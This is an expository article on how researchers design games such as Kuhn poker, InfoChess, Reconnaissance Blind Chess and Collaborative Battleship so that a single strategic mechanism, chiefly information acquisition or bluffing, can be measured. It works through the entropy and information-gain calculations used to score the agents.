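# Games designed to isolate one strategic mechanism in the study of agents

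## What it means for a game to isolate one mechanism

Economists, psychologists and computer scientists study strategic behaviour by having people or programs play games. A game has fixed rules and a definite result, and a researcher can run it many times and record every move. Games that people play for pleasure are hard to use for this because they draw on several abilities at once. A poker player may choose a bet by calculating the odds, reading the opponent and trying to mislead them, but the record shows only the size of the bet. To study one of these abilities, a researcher has to build a new game, or alter an old one, so that the moves reveal that ability and little else.

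In this field, a "mechanism" is the one strategic activity under study, such as acquiring information, bluffing or communicating. (Economists use the word differently in "mechanism design", where it means a set of rules.) A game, or a comparison between games, isolates a mechanism when a researcher can attribute differences in behaviour to that mechanism rather than to another goal the players had. The leading case is information acquisition, which almost every game with hidden cards or pieces involves but very few reward directly.

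### The parts of a game

In game theory, a game consists of players, the moves available to them at each point, what each player observes, and a payoff, which is the points, money or training signal a player receives under the rules. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) represents a game as a tree. Each branch is a move, each path from the root is a possible history of play, and each complete path ends in a payoff between −1 and +1. Players receive observations during play, and a player cannot distinguish two histories that contain the same observations and moves of their own.

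The state of a game is everything about the current position that affects how play can continue. Chess players see the whole state, but poker players see only part of it, which is called partial observability. The part a player can't see, such as the opponent's cards, is the hidden state. A policy is a rule for choosing a move based on what the player has seen. It can be random, such as betting with 70% probability in a given situation and passing otherwise.

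A belief is the set of probabilities that a player assigns to the possible hidden states. Suppose a pack holds only the cards 1, 2 and 3, and a player draws the 2. The opponent then holds the 1 or the 3, each with probability one half. If the opponent now bets, the player should update this belief based on how often this opponent bets with each card. A sound belief therefore depends partly on an estimate of the other player's policy, and this dependence causes much of the difficulty of games with hidden information.

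### One move, several purposes

Stratego shows the difficulty. Each player secretly arranges forty pieces of various ranks on a ten-by-ten board and tries to capture the enemy Flag. When a piece moves onto a square occupied by an enemy piece, both players see both pieces, and at least one leaves the board, usually the lower in rank. An attack can therefore win material, and it always gives each player information about the other's pieces. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of possible piece configurations above 10³³, so a large amount of information is at stake in these exchanges.

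DeepNash, a Stratego program from the AI company DeepMind, once had the chance to take an opponent's 6 with its own 9 but gave that move no weight. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the program "probably" valued keeping its 9 secret more than capturing the 6. They were right to hedge, because training rewarded DeepNash for winning and gave no separate reward for secrecy, so secrecy and material both entered its choice as means to a win. In another game, DeepNash had lost a 7 and an 8, but the opponent had exposed several top pieces and DeepNash had exposed none. It estimated its chance of winning at about 70%. That estimate combines the effects of the lost pieces and the informational lead, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

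Stronger play does not remove the problem. Ataraxos, a program built by Sokota and colleagues, beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated human player in the game's history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. It has a separate network that estimates the opponent's hidden pieces, so a researcher could work out how much each of its moves revealed about them. But Ataraxos picks moves by their expected effect on the result of the game, so even if an attack revealed a lot, that would not show that Ataraxos attacked to gain information.

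Chess with hidden pieces has the same problem. In Kriegspiel, which dates from 1899, players see only their own pieces, and an umpire who sees the whole board rejects illegal moves. A player who attempts a pawn capture may want to make the capture or to find out whether the square is occupied. In fog-of-war chess, also called dark chess, players see the squares their pieces could legally move to and win by taking the king. Almost any developing move therefore reveals more of the board as well as improving the player's position.

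Zhang and Sandholm, whose program Obscuro plays fog-of-war chess at a superhuman level, describe a capture that is also a bluff. White's bishop takes a piece on a defended square. Black could recapture, but doesn't know where the white queen is, and may lose a queen by recapturing if the white queen guards the bishop. White already knew the exact position, so the move had no value as a way to gain information, but it still combined material gain with deception.

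A version of Obscuro with a crude rating of positions, which counted only material and the number of squares each side could see, still scored 55% over 10,000 games against the best earlier program. Anyone who rates positions this way must decide how many visible squares are worth a pawn, and that choice affects the program's moves.

Murphy (2026) writes in *InfoChess* that information in these games is "typically instrumental to another goal". The goals are entangled in that the same moves serve two or more of them, and behaviour does not show which goal produced a move. Stratego has a very clear payoff, but knowing what a player ultimately wants does not show which of several means to that end a particular move was meant to supply.

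### Kuhn's three-card poker

One early approach was to make the game very small. *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, published by the mathematician Harold Kuhn in 1950, reduced the deck to three cards, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Ordinary five-card poker, by comparison, has 2,598,960 possible hands. In Kuhn's game, each player puts in an ante of one unit and draws one card. The first player then bets one more unit or passes. After a bet, the second player either calls by matching it or folds and loses the ante. After a pass, the second player can also pass, in which case the higher card wins one unit, or can bet, in which case the first player must call or fold. If a bet is called, the higher card wins two units. With six possible deals and five betting sequences, the game has thirty possible plays.

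That is few enough to solve by hand. A solution here is an equilibrium, a pair of policies such that neither player can do better by changing only their own. Kuhn found that the second player has just one equilibrium policy, while the first player has a family of them, each specified by a number *a* from 0 to 1/3.

| Card held | First player opens | First player, having passed, faces a bet | Second player after a pass | Second player facing a bet |
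|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bets with probability *a* | folds | bets with probability 1/3 | folds |
| 2 | passes | calls with probability *a* + 1/3 | passes | calls with probability 1/3 |
| 3 | bets with probability 3*a* | calls | bets | calls |

With both players at equilibrium, the first player loses 1/18 of a unit per hand on average.

The first player bets the 3 three times as often as the 1, and the reason lies with an opponent who holds the 2. Before any betting, that opponent thinks the 1 and the 3 equally likely. Once the first player bets, the 1:3 ratio moves the belief to one quarter for the 1 and three quarters for the 3. Calling then wins two units a quarter of the time and loses two units otherwise:

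¼ × 2 − ¾ × 2 = −1

Folding also loses exactly one unit, the ante. The holder of the 2 is therefore indifferent between calling and folding, and cannot exploit the first player by calling more or less often. If the first player bluffed more often than this, the holder of the 2 would do better to call every time, and if the first player bluffed less often, to fold every time.

The second player's calling rate likewise makes the first player indifferent between betting and passing with the 1. A first player who passes with the 1 always loses one unit. Betting loses two units against the 3. Against the 2, it loses two units if the opponent calls and wins one if the opponent folds. If the opponent calls with the 2 one time in three, the bet breaks even against that card and loses one unit on average across both cards, the same as passing.

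In Kuhn's game, a bet with the 1 can only be a bluff. The 1 loses every showdown, so the bet makes money only if the opponent folds a better card. In full poker, a player may also bet a weak hand because later cards could improve it, or to test an opponent's strength before the next round. Kuhn's game has no later cards or rounds, so a researcher can identify a bluff from the card and the action alone. Passing with the 3, which Kuhn calls underbidding, is equally easy to identify.

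He also varied the size of the bet, which is perhaps the most useful part of the paper for a game designer. If the bet is smaller than the ante, the first player must bluff at one fixed rate. If the bet is larger than the ante but less than double, the first player never bluffs, though the second player still does. At double the ante, nobody has to bluff. The cards and the order of play stay the same, so changing the bet alone removes the bluffing that the game was supposed to display.

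*Skill Issue* (Cheng, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) uses the transparency of Kuhn poker to study language models. Two copies of the same small model played each other, each given the rules in a different language. One model, Qwen, bet with the lowest card more than twice as often in some languages as in others. Wins and losses would barely have shown this, since the gap in results between the best and worst languages, averaged over three models, was smaller in Kuhn poker than in any of the other five games tested.

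A match lasted three hands, and whoever had more chips at the end won, so a player who was behind before the last hand had reason to take risks. Kuhn's equilibrium doesn't account for this, so a comparison with Kuhn's fractions wouldn't be reliable, though a comparison between languages still is. The rules establish what a bet with the lowest card can achieve, but not that the player understood this, since a confused player could make the same bet.

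The indifference just described also makes results a poor measure of bluffing. Against a second player at equilibrium, a first player loses the same 1/18 per hand whether it bluffs with every 1 or with none. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern on a larger scale in a family of computer-generated betting games that includes Kuhn poker. On 27 games with known equilibria, the leading language models broke even against equilibrium play. Each model was then given the identical situation ten times, at points where the equilibrium calls for a random choice. No model randomised as the equilibrium does, and the strongest ones nearly always gave the more common action. An opponent who knew these habits could have won only a little from them, about 0.06 chips per deal on average against the top group. Still, a researcher who looked only at the scores would have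 credited the models with a skill at randomising that they did not show.

### Measuring what a player learns

Bluffing in Kuhn poker is a matter of yes or no. Information comes in amounts, so the study of information acquisition needs a unit. The usual measure is entropy, which expresses the uncertainty of a belief in bits. If *p* stands for the probability of each possibility, then

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

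where the sum runs over all possibilities. When *n* possibilities are equally likely this reduces to log₂ *n*. A king that may stand on any of eight squares with equal probability leaves an entropy of 3 bits, and it would take three well-chosen yes/no questions to find it.

Expected information gain is the average reduction in entropy expected from a look or a question. If the king is equally likely to be on any of eight squares, the entropy is 3 bits. Asking "Is the king on one of these four squares?" leaves four candidates whether the answer is yes or no. That is 2 bits of entropy, so the expected gain is 1 bit.

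Suppose the player can instead see the exact contents of the same four squares. Half the time the king is on one of them, and the uncertainty drops to zero. The other half of the time the king is on one of the four unseen squares, and 2 bits of uncertainty remain. The average remaining entropy is ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1 bit, so the gain is 2 bits. This is twice the gain from the question about the same squares, because a look that finds the king also shows which square it is on.

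Murphy gives the general form. Add up the belief on all squares that will stay hidden after a move, and call the total *q*. Rescale the probabilities on those squares so that they sum to one, and compute their entropy, H(hidden). Then

expected gain = H(now) − *q* × H(hidden)

With eight equally likely squares, looking at one gains 0.54 bits and looking at seven gains the full 3, because if all seven are empty, the king must be on the eighth. The gain depends on the belief, so if a player puts half the probability on one square, looking at that square gains 1 bit. A researcher scoring where a player chooses to look must therefore decide whether to use the player's own belief or the one a perfect reasoner would hold.

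The most informative action is not always the best one. In *Information Acquisition Under Resource Limitations in a Noisy Environment*, Soloviev and Halpern (2020) analyse a one-player game that consists almost entirely of gathering information. Each of two statements is equally likely to be true or false, and the player has to judge whether at least one is true. The player gets two tests, each of which gives the right answer three times in four, and may then guess or decline. A correct guess scores 1, a wrong guess scores −16, and declining scores 0.

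With these payoffs, the best plan is to test one statement twice and ignore the other, even though both are equally relevant. A guess breaks even only if it has a 16/17 chance of being right, about 94.1%. If the player tests each statement once and both tests come back "true", the probability that at least one statement is true is 15/16, or 93.75%, which is slightly too low. Testing the same statement twice and getting "true" both times gives 95%, which is just enough. Testing both statements still yields more information about the answer on average, roughly 0.13 bits against 0.11, and it becomes the better plan if the penalty for a wrong guess is 1 instead of 16. A researcher who attributed a player's neglect of one statement to carelessness would therefore have overlooked the effect of the penalty.

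### Fixing what players want

All of this assumes that players want what the rules reward. Experimental economists faced this problem early, because market theory can make predictions only when preferences are known, and nobody can observe what a good is worth to someone else. Vernon Smith solved it by supplying the preferences himself. He had participants trade a fictitious good and told each buyer what a unit was worth. If the experimenter assigns a buyer a value of $3 and the buyer pays $2, the buyer keeps the $1 difference. The experimenter then knows supply and demand exactly, and can compute the price that theory predicts and check whether trading reaches it.

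Economists call this practice induced value. It works when participants prefer more money to less, understand how their earnings depend on their choices, and can earn enough to outweigh boredom, pride or a wish to please the experimenter. Sokota and colleagues followed the same reasoning when they paid Niemeijer $1,000 to play Ataraxos, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. These payments matched their scoring, which counted a draw as half a win.

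A program's aims can match a game's payoffs more or less closely. When a program learns by trial and error from a training signal, the payoff shapes its policy directly. Shadarevian and colleagues instead gave language models the rules in a prompt and instructed them to maximise expected chips. A model cannot spend chips, so the researcher relies on it to follow the instruction. Poor play might then come from weak strategy or from pursuing something else, such as winning the hand.

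### The choices open to a designer

A designer must first choose whether to reward victory and try to infer the mechanism from the moves, as in Stratego, or to reward the mechanism itself, as in InfoChess, which is scored only on finding the opponent's king. Rewarding the mechanism removes rival motives, but it also gives players a motive they would seldom have elsewhere, because people mostly want information as a means to something else.

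Games also differ in how hidden information arises. In Kuhn poker it comes from the shuffle, so the correct belief before the betting is common to everyone, and a researcher can tell when a player has it wrong. In Stratego and fog-of-war chess, the players' own decisions create the hidden information. A player's beliefs therefore depend from the start on how they expect the opponent to play, and two sensible players may disagree without either having made a mistake.

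Removing parts of a game is the most visible step in isolating a mechanism, and the easiest to overdo. Kuhn reduced poker to three cards and one round of betting. With only two cards, each player would know what the other held, and bluffing would be impossible. The double-sized bet does similar damage, but it is harder to notice because the game looks unchanged.

The last element is a standard of comparison, because a measured rate of behaviour is hard to interpret without one. In Kuhn poker, a player who opens at random bets the lowest card half the time. That is more than any equilibrium allows, and judged on that figure alone, the player would look like a bold bluffer. But the same player also bets the highest card only half the time, and bets the middle card just as often, though an equilibrium player never opens with a bet on it. The standard can be a computed optimum, as in Kuhn poker,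 the same player under another condition, as with the language models, or a second version of the game that differs in one feature.

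## InfoChess, a game scored only on finding the opponent's king

InfoChess uses the board and some of the pieces of chess, but players score by locating the opponent's king instead of capturing it. On every turn, each player assigns probabilities to the squares where that king might be, and scores more the more probability they put on the right one. Murphy, of the New Jersey Institute of Technology, gave both players the same pieces and the same goal, so each searches for the opponent's king while trying to hide their own.

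### The rules and the motives they remove

On each turn, a player moves one piece other than the king, then moves the king, and then divides a total probability of 1 among the 64 squares according to how likely the opponent's king is to be on each. The score for the turn is the probability assigned to the king's actual square, so a player who can see the king assigns all the probability to its square and earns 1 point. Each side has 25 turns, so the maximum score is 25 points.

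Squares that a player can't see are "in the fog". A player sees the squares next to each of their pieces. They also see along rows and columns from their rooks and along diagonals from their bishops, but not past an enemy pawn. Every piece moves one square in any direction, and two pieces can't share a square. The pieces therefore differ only in what they let their owner see or stop the opponent from seeing.

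The most important change is that pieces cannot be captured. This removes material gain as a motive, along with threats, exchanges and defence. A player can move a rook close to the enemy pieces to get a better view without risking the rook. Equal movement also removes a common reason for moving in chess, to give a powerful piece more freedom.

Because every piece sees its neighbours, players always know which moves are legal and cannot probe the board by trying illegal ones, as they can in Kriegspiel.

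The 25-turn limit prevents an early win, so players have no reason to give up information for a quick finish. Murphy found that when a program tried only to see as much as possible, its uncertainty stopped falling after 10 to 15 turns. Players would have spent almost all of a much shorter game opening up their view, and most of a much longer one hiding.

Each turn includes two movements, one of them reserved for the king. In human play with only one movement per turn, players moved their kings little because doing so meant giving up a chance to improve their view. The separate king move removes that trade-off.

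At the start, each king is placed at random on one of four back-row squares. This rule addresses luck more than players' motives, by limiting how much openings vary and reducing the advantage of moving first. It also gives players some initial information about where the opposing king is. Four equally likely squares leave 2 bits of entropy, compared with 6 if the king were equally likely to be anywhere on the board.

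Knowledge of the king's position doesn't last. A king seen a moment ago can be on any of up to nine squares after the opponent's turn, which is as much as 3.2 bits of uncertainty. Players therefore have to keep looking, and hiding remains worthwhile even after the opponent has found the king.

### What a look is worth

Most of Murphy's programs rate a move by its expected information gain. Let *q*(*x*) be the player's belief that the king is on square *x*, F the set of squares that will still be in the fog after the move, and *q*_F the total belief on those squares. A sighting leaves no uncertainty, so only the foggy squares contribute to the average entropy that remains. Written out square by square, it is

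expected entropy after the move = −Σ *q*(*x*) log₂ (*q*(*x*) / *q*_F), summed over F

Subtracting this from the entropy before the move and cancelling the terms for the foggy squares leaves

expected gain = −Σ *q*(*x*) log₂ *q*(*x*), summed over the visible squares, − *q*_F log₂ *q*_F

This is the entropy of what the player is about to see, counting "no king in view" as one possible result. The most informative move is the one whose result the player finds hardest to predict.

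For example, a player on a six-square board might think the king is on one square with probability 1/2, on another with probability 1/4, and on each of the other four with probability 1/16. The entropy of this distribution is 2 bits. A pawn move would uncover the four least likely squares, and a rook move the other two.

| Move | Squares uncovered | Belief left in the fog | Entropy if no king appears | Expected entropy | Expected gain |
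|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | four, at 1/16 each | 3/4 | 0.92 bits | 0.69 bits | 1.31 bits |
| Rook | two, at 1/2 and 1/4 | 1/4 | 2 bits | 0.50 bits | 1.50 bits |

The rook move reveals half as many squares but is still the better way to gain information. It finds nothing only a quarter of the time, and the player is then exactly as uncertain as before.

The formula assumes that the foggy squares keep their relative probabilities when no king appears, although the other pieces that come into view might be evidence of where the king is. It also assumes that the set of uncovered squares is known in advance, although in a real game a pawn hidden in the fog could block part of a rook's view.

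### The programs

Murphy wrote five heuristic agents, which are programs that follow fixed rules. One of them, Random, moves at random. The other four cover every combination of two design choices, which are where they get their belief about the enemy king and whether they try to hide their own king.

| | King moves at random | King hides |
|---|---|---|
| Belief spread evenly over the fog | VisMax | HidingVisMax |
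| Belief from a trained network | BeliefMax | HidingBeliefMax |

VisMax makes whichever move uncovers the most squares, which is the same as maximising expected gain if the enemy king is equally likely to be on any hidden square. It doesn't use the history of the game, so when the king steps out of view, VisMax treats hidden squares on the far side of the board as just as likely to hold it as those nearby. BeliefMax also maximises expected gain, but it uses a neural network to estimate the king's location from the game history as the player saw it. The network also estimates how likely the opponent is to see each square, and the two hiding agents move their king to the legal square with the lowest estimate.

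The network is a small two-layer transformer, the type of network used in language models. Murphy trained it to predict the true position of the opponent's king, using 15 passes over 10,000 games between Random and VisMax agents. Neither agent hides its king, so the network learned to predict the positions of kings that move at random.

The sixth program learned its moves by reinforcement learning, which makes a program more likely to repeat moves that were followed by good results. Murphy kept the main part of the belief network fixed and trained a new part to score each possible move. Training ran for 45,000 episodes in batches of ten games. The program played copies of itself 30% of the time, HidingBeliefMax 20%, each of the other three agents in the grid 15% and Random 5%. Its reward on each turn was its own score minus the opponent's. It used the same network as BeliefMax to state its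 belief about the king, so any advantage over BeliefMax against the same opponent must come from its moves.

### Who beat whom

Each pair of different agents played 200 games, with each agent taking White in half of them. Agents with the trained belief scored higher than their counterparts with the even belief, whether or not they hid. Hiding lowered the opponent's score with either kind of belief. HidingBeliefMax, which combines hiding with the trained belief, was the strongest of the five heuristic agents.

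The effect of hiding is the easier of the two to interpret because VisMax and HidingVisMax differ only in how the king moves. BeliefMax differs from VisMax in two ways, since it uses the better belief to choose its moves and also reports that belief for scoring. With forty squares in the fog, VisMax earns only 1/40 of a point on a turn when it can't see the king, so its score is close to a count of sightings. BeliefMax can score well on such turns by guessing well, so it might beat VisMax even if both made identical moves. Separating the effects of better moves and better guesses would take an agent that moves like VisMax but reports the network's belief, and the grid doesn't include one.

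Counts of the pieces moved in 1,000 games per agent give some independent evidence that the choice of where to look changed too. VisMax moved pawns more often than Random did, because a pawn move uncovers several squares near the player's own side. BeliefMax moved pawns much less, as in the six-square example, where a player with an even belief would move the pawn but one with a better belief would move the rook.

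The learned agent beat all five heuristic agents. It moved rooks more than bishops, while the heuristic agents did the opposite.

The learned agent's strongest rival was BeliefMax rather than HidingBeliefMax, although hiding had helped against every other kind of opponent Murphy discusses. VisMax also did slightly better against the learned agent than HidingVisMax did. Murphy suggests that hiding makes a king easier to predict, because a hiding agent always moves its king to the square it considers safest. An opponent that has played it thousands of times can learn where such kings go, but it can't learn this for a king that moves at random.

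This explanation is plausible but untested. The learned agent's stated beliefs came from a network that had never trained on a hiding king, so the agent could have exploited a pattern only through its moves, by pointing its pieces at the places where hiders go. Practice might also explain why HidingBeliefMax did worse than BeliefMax, since the learned agent trained against it more often, but it wouldn't explain why HidingVisMax did worse than VisMax, since the learned agent trained against those two equally often. Replacing the hiding rule with one that chooses at random among several safe squares would test Murphy's idea directly.

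The turn-by-turn scores suggest that the learned agent gained its advantage over BeliefMax only in the opening turns. Against HidingBeliefMax, it did better later in the game, when both sides have opened up their view and hiding matters most.

### Three measures of uncertainty

The scores show who found the king but give little indication of why. A player might score low because they were uncertain, because they held a mistaken belief, or because their opponent hid well. Murphy therefore tracked three other quantities on each turn.

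The simplest measure is belief entropy, the entropy of the player's own belief *q*. It measures how unsure the player is, but a player with low entropy can still be wrong about where the king is. For an agent that spreads its belief evenly over the foggy squares, belief entropy is the logarithm of the number of those squares.

Oracle cross entropy brings in the truth. It is the average of −log₂ *q*(*k*), where *k* is the square the king is actually on, so it measures how surprised the player would be if someone revealed the king. The name refers to an oracle because only an observer who knows the hidden position can compute it. If *p* stands for the true probabilities of the king's position, given how the opponent plays, then

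oracle cross entropy = H(*p*) + D(*p* ‖ *q*)

H(*p*) is the uncertainty that even a perfect reasoner would have. D(*p* ‖ *q*), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra surprise from believing *q* when the truth is *p*, and it is zero only if the two are the same. Suppose a king is equally likely to be on either of two squares, and a player is 90% sure it is on one of them. The player's belief entropy is 0.47 bits, but the oracle cross entropy is 1.74 bits. One bit of that is unavoidable, and the other 0.74 bits come from overconfidence.

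In most pairings the oracle cross entropy stayed close to the belief entropy. Murphy takes this as a sign that the beliefs were well calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities matched how often the king was there. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because for VisMax the two measures must agree however poor its belief is. VisMax spreads its belief evenly over the *n* foggy squares, so its belief entropy is log₂ *n*, and its oracle cross entropy is also log₂ *n* wherever in the fog the king is.

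Observer cross entropy uses only what the player can see. It measures the player's average surprise at learning, after a move, either that the king is on a particular visible square or that it is somewhere in the fog. It is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that a player gets the best expected score only by reporting its true belief. An agent could be trained on it without being shown where the hidden king is, but this training guarantees correct predictions only about what the agent will see.

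The six-square board shows why that falls short. Suppose the player is right about the two likely squares, but the king is never on three of the other four and is on the last one with probability 1/4. After the rook move, the player expects to see the king on the likely squares with probabilities 1/2 and 1/4, and to see nothing with probability 1/4. These predictions are all correct, so repeating the look won't reveal that the belief about the fog is wrong by half a bit. Belief entropy and oracle cross entropy don't reveal the mistake either, since both equal 2 bits. A pawn move that uncovered the four unlikely squares would expose it, because the king would appear on the last one four times as often as the player expected.

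By the data processing inequality, merging several possibilities into one observation can hide the difference between a belief and the truth but can never enlarge it. A player who sees part of the board can therefore discover some errors and not others, depending on the player's own moves. A player who always chooses the observation with the highest expected gain would keep making the rook move here and missing the error.

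In Murphy's games, observer cross entropy revealed little for the weaker agents. Against the learned agent, it indicated bad predictions late in the game, and the oracle measure also differed from the belief entropy. Murphy concludes that the learned agent moves its king in ways the belief network fails to predict. Because the network had trained only on kings that moved randomly, this shows that the learned agent found a weakness in that particular network. A network trained on kings that hide might not have the same weakness.

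### Looking as a separate action

Reconnaissance Blind Chess separates looking from moving in a different way. Newman, Richardson and colleagues introduced it at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory in *Reconnaissance Blind Multi-Chess* (2016), as a test bed for deciding where to point military sensors. Players can't see the enemy pieces, but before each chess move they pick a three-by-three block of squares and see exactly what stands there. The opponent isn't told which block, according to Johns Hopkins APL's *Game Rules*. Whoever captures the enemy king wins.

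Clark (2021), in *Deep Synoptic Monte Carlo Planning in Reconnaissance Blind Chess*, contrasts choosing a block of squares to look at with Kriegspiel, where learning from rejected moves "entangles the positional and informational aspects of the game". Looking at a block changes nothing on the board, so a researcher can be certain that the player did it for information. A researcher can't be certain of this in InfoChess, because players look by moving pieces.

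Players of Reconnaissance Blind Chess want information in order to capture the king. In a game that Newman and colleagues describe, White used a look to confirm where the Black king was and then took it with a bishop. If White was already fairly confident of the king's position, the look gained few bits, and a researcher who scored players on bits gained would mark White down. The look was still the right choice, because a failed attack could have lost the game. Newman and colleagues warn that measures based purely on information may miss the tactical value of a look.

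Players also learn from the move phase. A rook, bishop or queen that runs into an unseen piece captures it and stops there, which tells the player where the piece was. Moves can also help a player hide information. In one game, Clark's program, Penumbra, moved its queen next to the enemy king's defences. The opponent looked in the wrong place and could narrow the queen's position down only to 25 squares, and the queen took the king on the next turn. In another game Penumbra tried a similar move, but the opponent found the queen and captured it. *On the Complexity of Reconnaissance Blind Chess*, from 2018, points out that even passing can help, because the opponent can't easily verify that nothing has moved.

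Clark found that, across 98,000 past games, players won less often when they had to consider more positions possible. That fits the idea that information helps win games, but stronger players may be better at both gathering information and playing chess, and the comparison doesn't separate these explanations.

An older experiment did vary the weight a player gave to information. *Playing "Invisible Chess" with Information-Theoretic Advisors* (Bud, Albrecht and colleagues, 2001) used ordinary chess in which the opponent couldn't see certain pieces. The program scored each move by adding a chess engine's rating to a rating of how much the move would either raise the opponent's entropy or lower the program's own. The researchers ran 500 games for each setting. When both sides had an invisible queen, a small weight on hiding raised the program's share of wins to 57.2%. A weight a hundred times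 larger cut it to 13.6%, because the program made bad chess moves to stay hidden.

The benefit of seeking information depended on the invisible piece. With a moderate weight on seeking, the program won 71.6% of games when each side had an invisible bishop, but only 45% when each had an invisible queen, which can be on any square and is hard to find. These figures measure how much information helps in winning at chess with a particular piece, and they would change with the chess engine. InfoChess needs no such weights because information is the score, but it doesn't measure how useful that information would be for any further purpose.

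### Hiders and seekers

Hide-and-seek also scores agents on visibility. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of simulated agents to play it in a world with walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each step the hiders receive +1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers receive the opposite. For the first 40% of each game the seekers can't move and neither team scores, which gives the hiders time to prepare.

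The agents got much of their success from handling objects. Hiders built shelters from boxes, seekers used ramps to get in, and hiders then learned to lock the ramps away. After 380 million games, seekers had learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter. A hider's score therefore depends on building and teamwork as well as on any grasp of what the seekers can see. Scores also changed for reasons unrelated to skill. The hiders' average kept falling even after they learned to stop the box-riding, probably because small teams ran out of time to lock every box. In its summary of the work, OpenAI cautions that reward alone can't show whether both sides are improving or have stalled.

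Murphy instead objects that unequal roles make the agents' incentives harder to interpret. In InfoChess, both players have the same abilities, so over many games with the colours swapped, a difference in score reflects how they play. In hide-and-seek, it may only reflect an advantage that the rules give to one side. But Murphy's argument overlooks a merit of separate roles. A hider in hide-and-seek has nothing to seek, so none of its moves can be an attempt to find someone, whereas an InfoChess player always has to both hide and seek.

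### How far the isolation goes

The rules of InfoChess remove material gain and early victory, but the game still tests two skills, seeking and hiding. A player's score depends on how well they search and how well the opponent hides, and the winner is the player who does better at the two combined. Murphy reads the scores separately when comparing agents, since a player's own score reflects seeking and the opponent's score reflects how well the player hides. The learned agent, however, trained on the difference between the scores, so its training never distinguished finding a king from hiding one. Training one copy only to raise its own score and another only to lower the opponent's would show which moves belong to which skill.

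A single move can also serve both purposes. A pawn reveals the squares around it and blocks the opponent's line of sight, while the king reveals neighbouring squares but must stay out of view. The purpose is clear for the heuristic agents, because Murphy programmed their pieces to seek and their kings to hide or wander. When the learned agent or a person moves a pawn, the record doesn't show whether the aim was to see or to block. Stratego has a similar problem on a larger scale, but its two goals are information and material, whereas both goals here are informational.

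A separate difficulty is that the belief network was trained on the true positions of hidden kings, which no player ever receives, although during a game it uses only what the player can see. Baker and colleagues gave their agents similar help, using the full state in training to estimate how well a game was going. Training on the true positions doesn't make comparisons between agents that use the same network unfair, since all of them benefit equally. But the results can't show that an agent could learn to infer the king's position from play alone, and the six-square example suggests that an agent trained that way would still make some errors.

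Murphy made several concessions to human players, including a simple scoring rule, and released a public version of the game, but reports no experiment with people. The results so far come from six programs, four of which seek information because Murphy programmed them to. It is still unknown whether people would focus only on the probabilities or chase the king out of habit from chess.

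## Separating the decision to ask from the decision to act

InfoChess scores players on information itself, so it can't show whether a player knows what a piece of information is worth. To study that, a designer has to give the player another goal and separate the moves that gather information from the moves that pursue the goal. Reconnaissance Blind Chess does this with its separate look, but the value of a look depends on how well the player plays chess. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) uses a much simpler goal by adapting Battleship, the children's game of finding and sinking ships hidden on a grid.

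### Collaborative Battleship

The two players, a Captain and a Spotter, are on the same team. The board is an eight-by-eight grid with four hidden ships, each two to five squares long. The Captain sees only the squares uncovered so far, and on each turn either asks a question or shoots at a square, which uncovers it. The Spotter sees the whole board but can answer only yes or no, so each answer carries at most one bit of information. The Captain has 15 questions and 40 shots, and the team wins if it sinks every ship before the shots run out.

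Since the players share a goal, the Spotter has no motive to mislead and the Captain has nothing to hide. The Captain also has separate budgets for questions and shots. Asking whether there is a ship in row C uncovers no squares, so the Captain's only reason to ask is to get information. The separation works in only one direction, because a shot can sink a ship but also shows what was on the square. A Captain might therefore shoot at an unlikely square to rule something out.

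The main measure of success is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of shots that hit and the share of ship squares found. A Captain who sinks every ship without a miss scores 1.

### What a question is worth

Grand and colleagues measure a question by having a language model translate it into a short program that takes a board and returns yes or no. For example, "Does E7 have a part of a ship?" becomes a check on one square. Some questions, such as whether row E contains any undiscovered ship, depend on what the Captain has already seen, so the program also takes the Captain's view.

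There are about a billion possible boards, too many to check one by one, so the computer keeps a sample of them. It weights each board by how well it fits the shots and answers so far, then runs the program on every board in the sample. The total weight of the boards for which the program returns "yes" is *p*, the probability that the true answer is yes.

Spotters make mistakes, so the calculation includes an error rate, ε. The Captain hears "yes" either because the true answer is yes and the Spotter gets it right, or because it is no and the Spotter gets it wrong. The probability of hearing "yes" is therefore

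*p*(1 − ε) + (1 − *p*)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)*p*

and the expected information gain is

gain = H(ε + (1 − 2ε)*p*) − H(ε)

where H(*x*) is the entropy of a yes/no event with probability *x*. The first term measures how unpredictable the answer is. The second subtracts the part of that unpredictability that comes from the Spotter's mistakes, which says nothing about the ships.

With an error rate of 10%, H(ε) is 0.469 bits, and the gain depends on *p* as follows.

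| Chance that the true answer is "yes" | Chance of hearing "yes" | Gain with no errors | Gain with 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 0.531 bits |
| 10% | 18% | 0.469 bits | 0.211 bits |
| 0% | 10% | 0 | 0 |

The Captain's change of belief shows why errors do more damage to the lopsided question. After each answer, the computer multiplies a board's weight by 0.9 if the board agrees with the answer and by 0.1 if it disagrees. Suppose "yes" had a 10% chance of being true and the Spotter says "yes". A correct yes and a mistaken one each had a 9% chance of occurring, so this surprising answer leaves the Captain 50% sure that "yes" is true.

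An answer can be unpredictable without being informative. Markant and Gureckis (2014), in *A preference for the unpredictable over the informative during self-directed learning*, give the example of flipping a coin believed to be fair. The result is as uncertain as possible, but neither heads nor tails would change that belief much. They found that people choose what to look at by how unpredictable the result is, which works well unless some sources are less reliable than others. Collaborative Battleship can't distinguish choosing by unpredictability from choosing by information gain as long as the calculation uses one error rate for every question. In that case, the question with the most unpredictable answer always has the highest gain.

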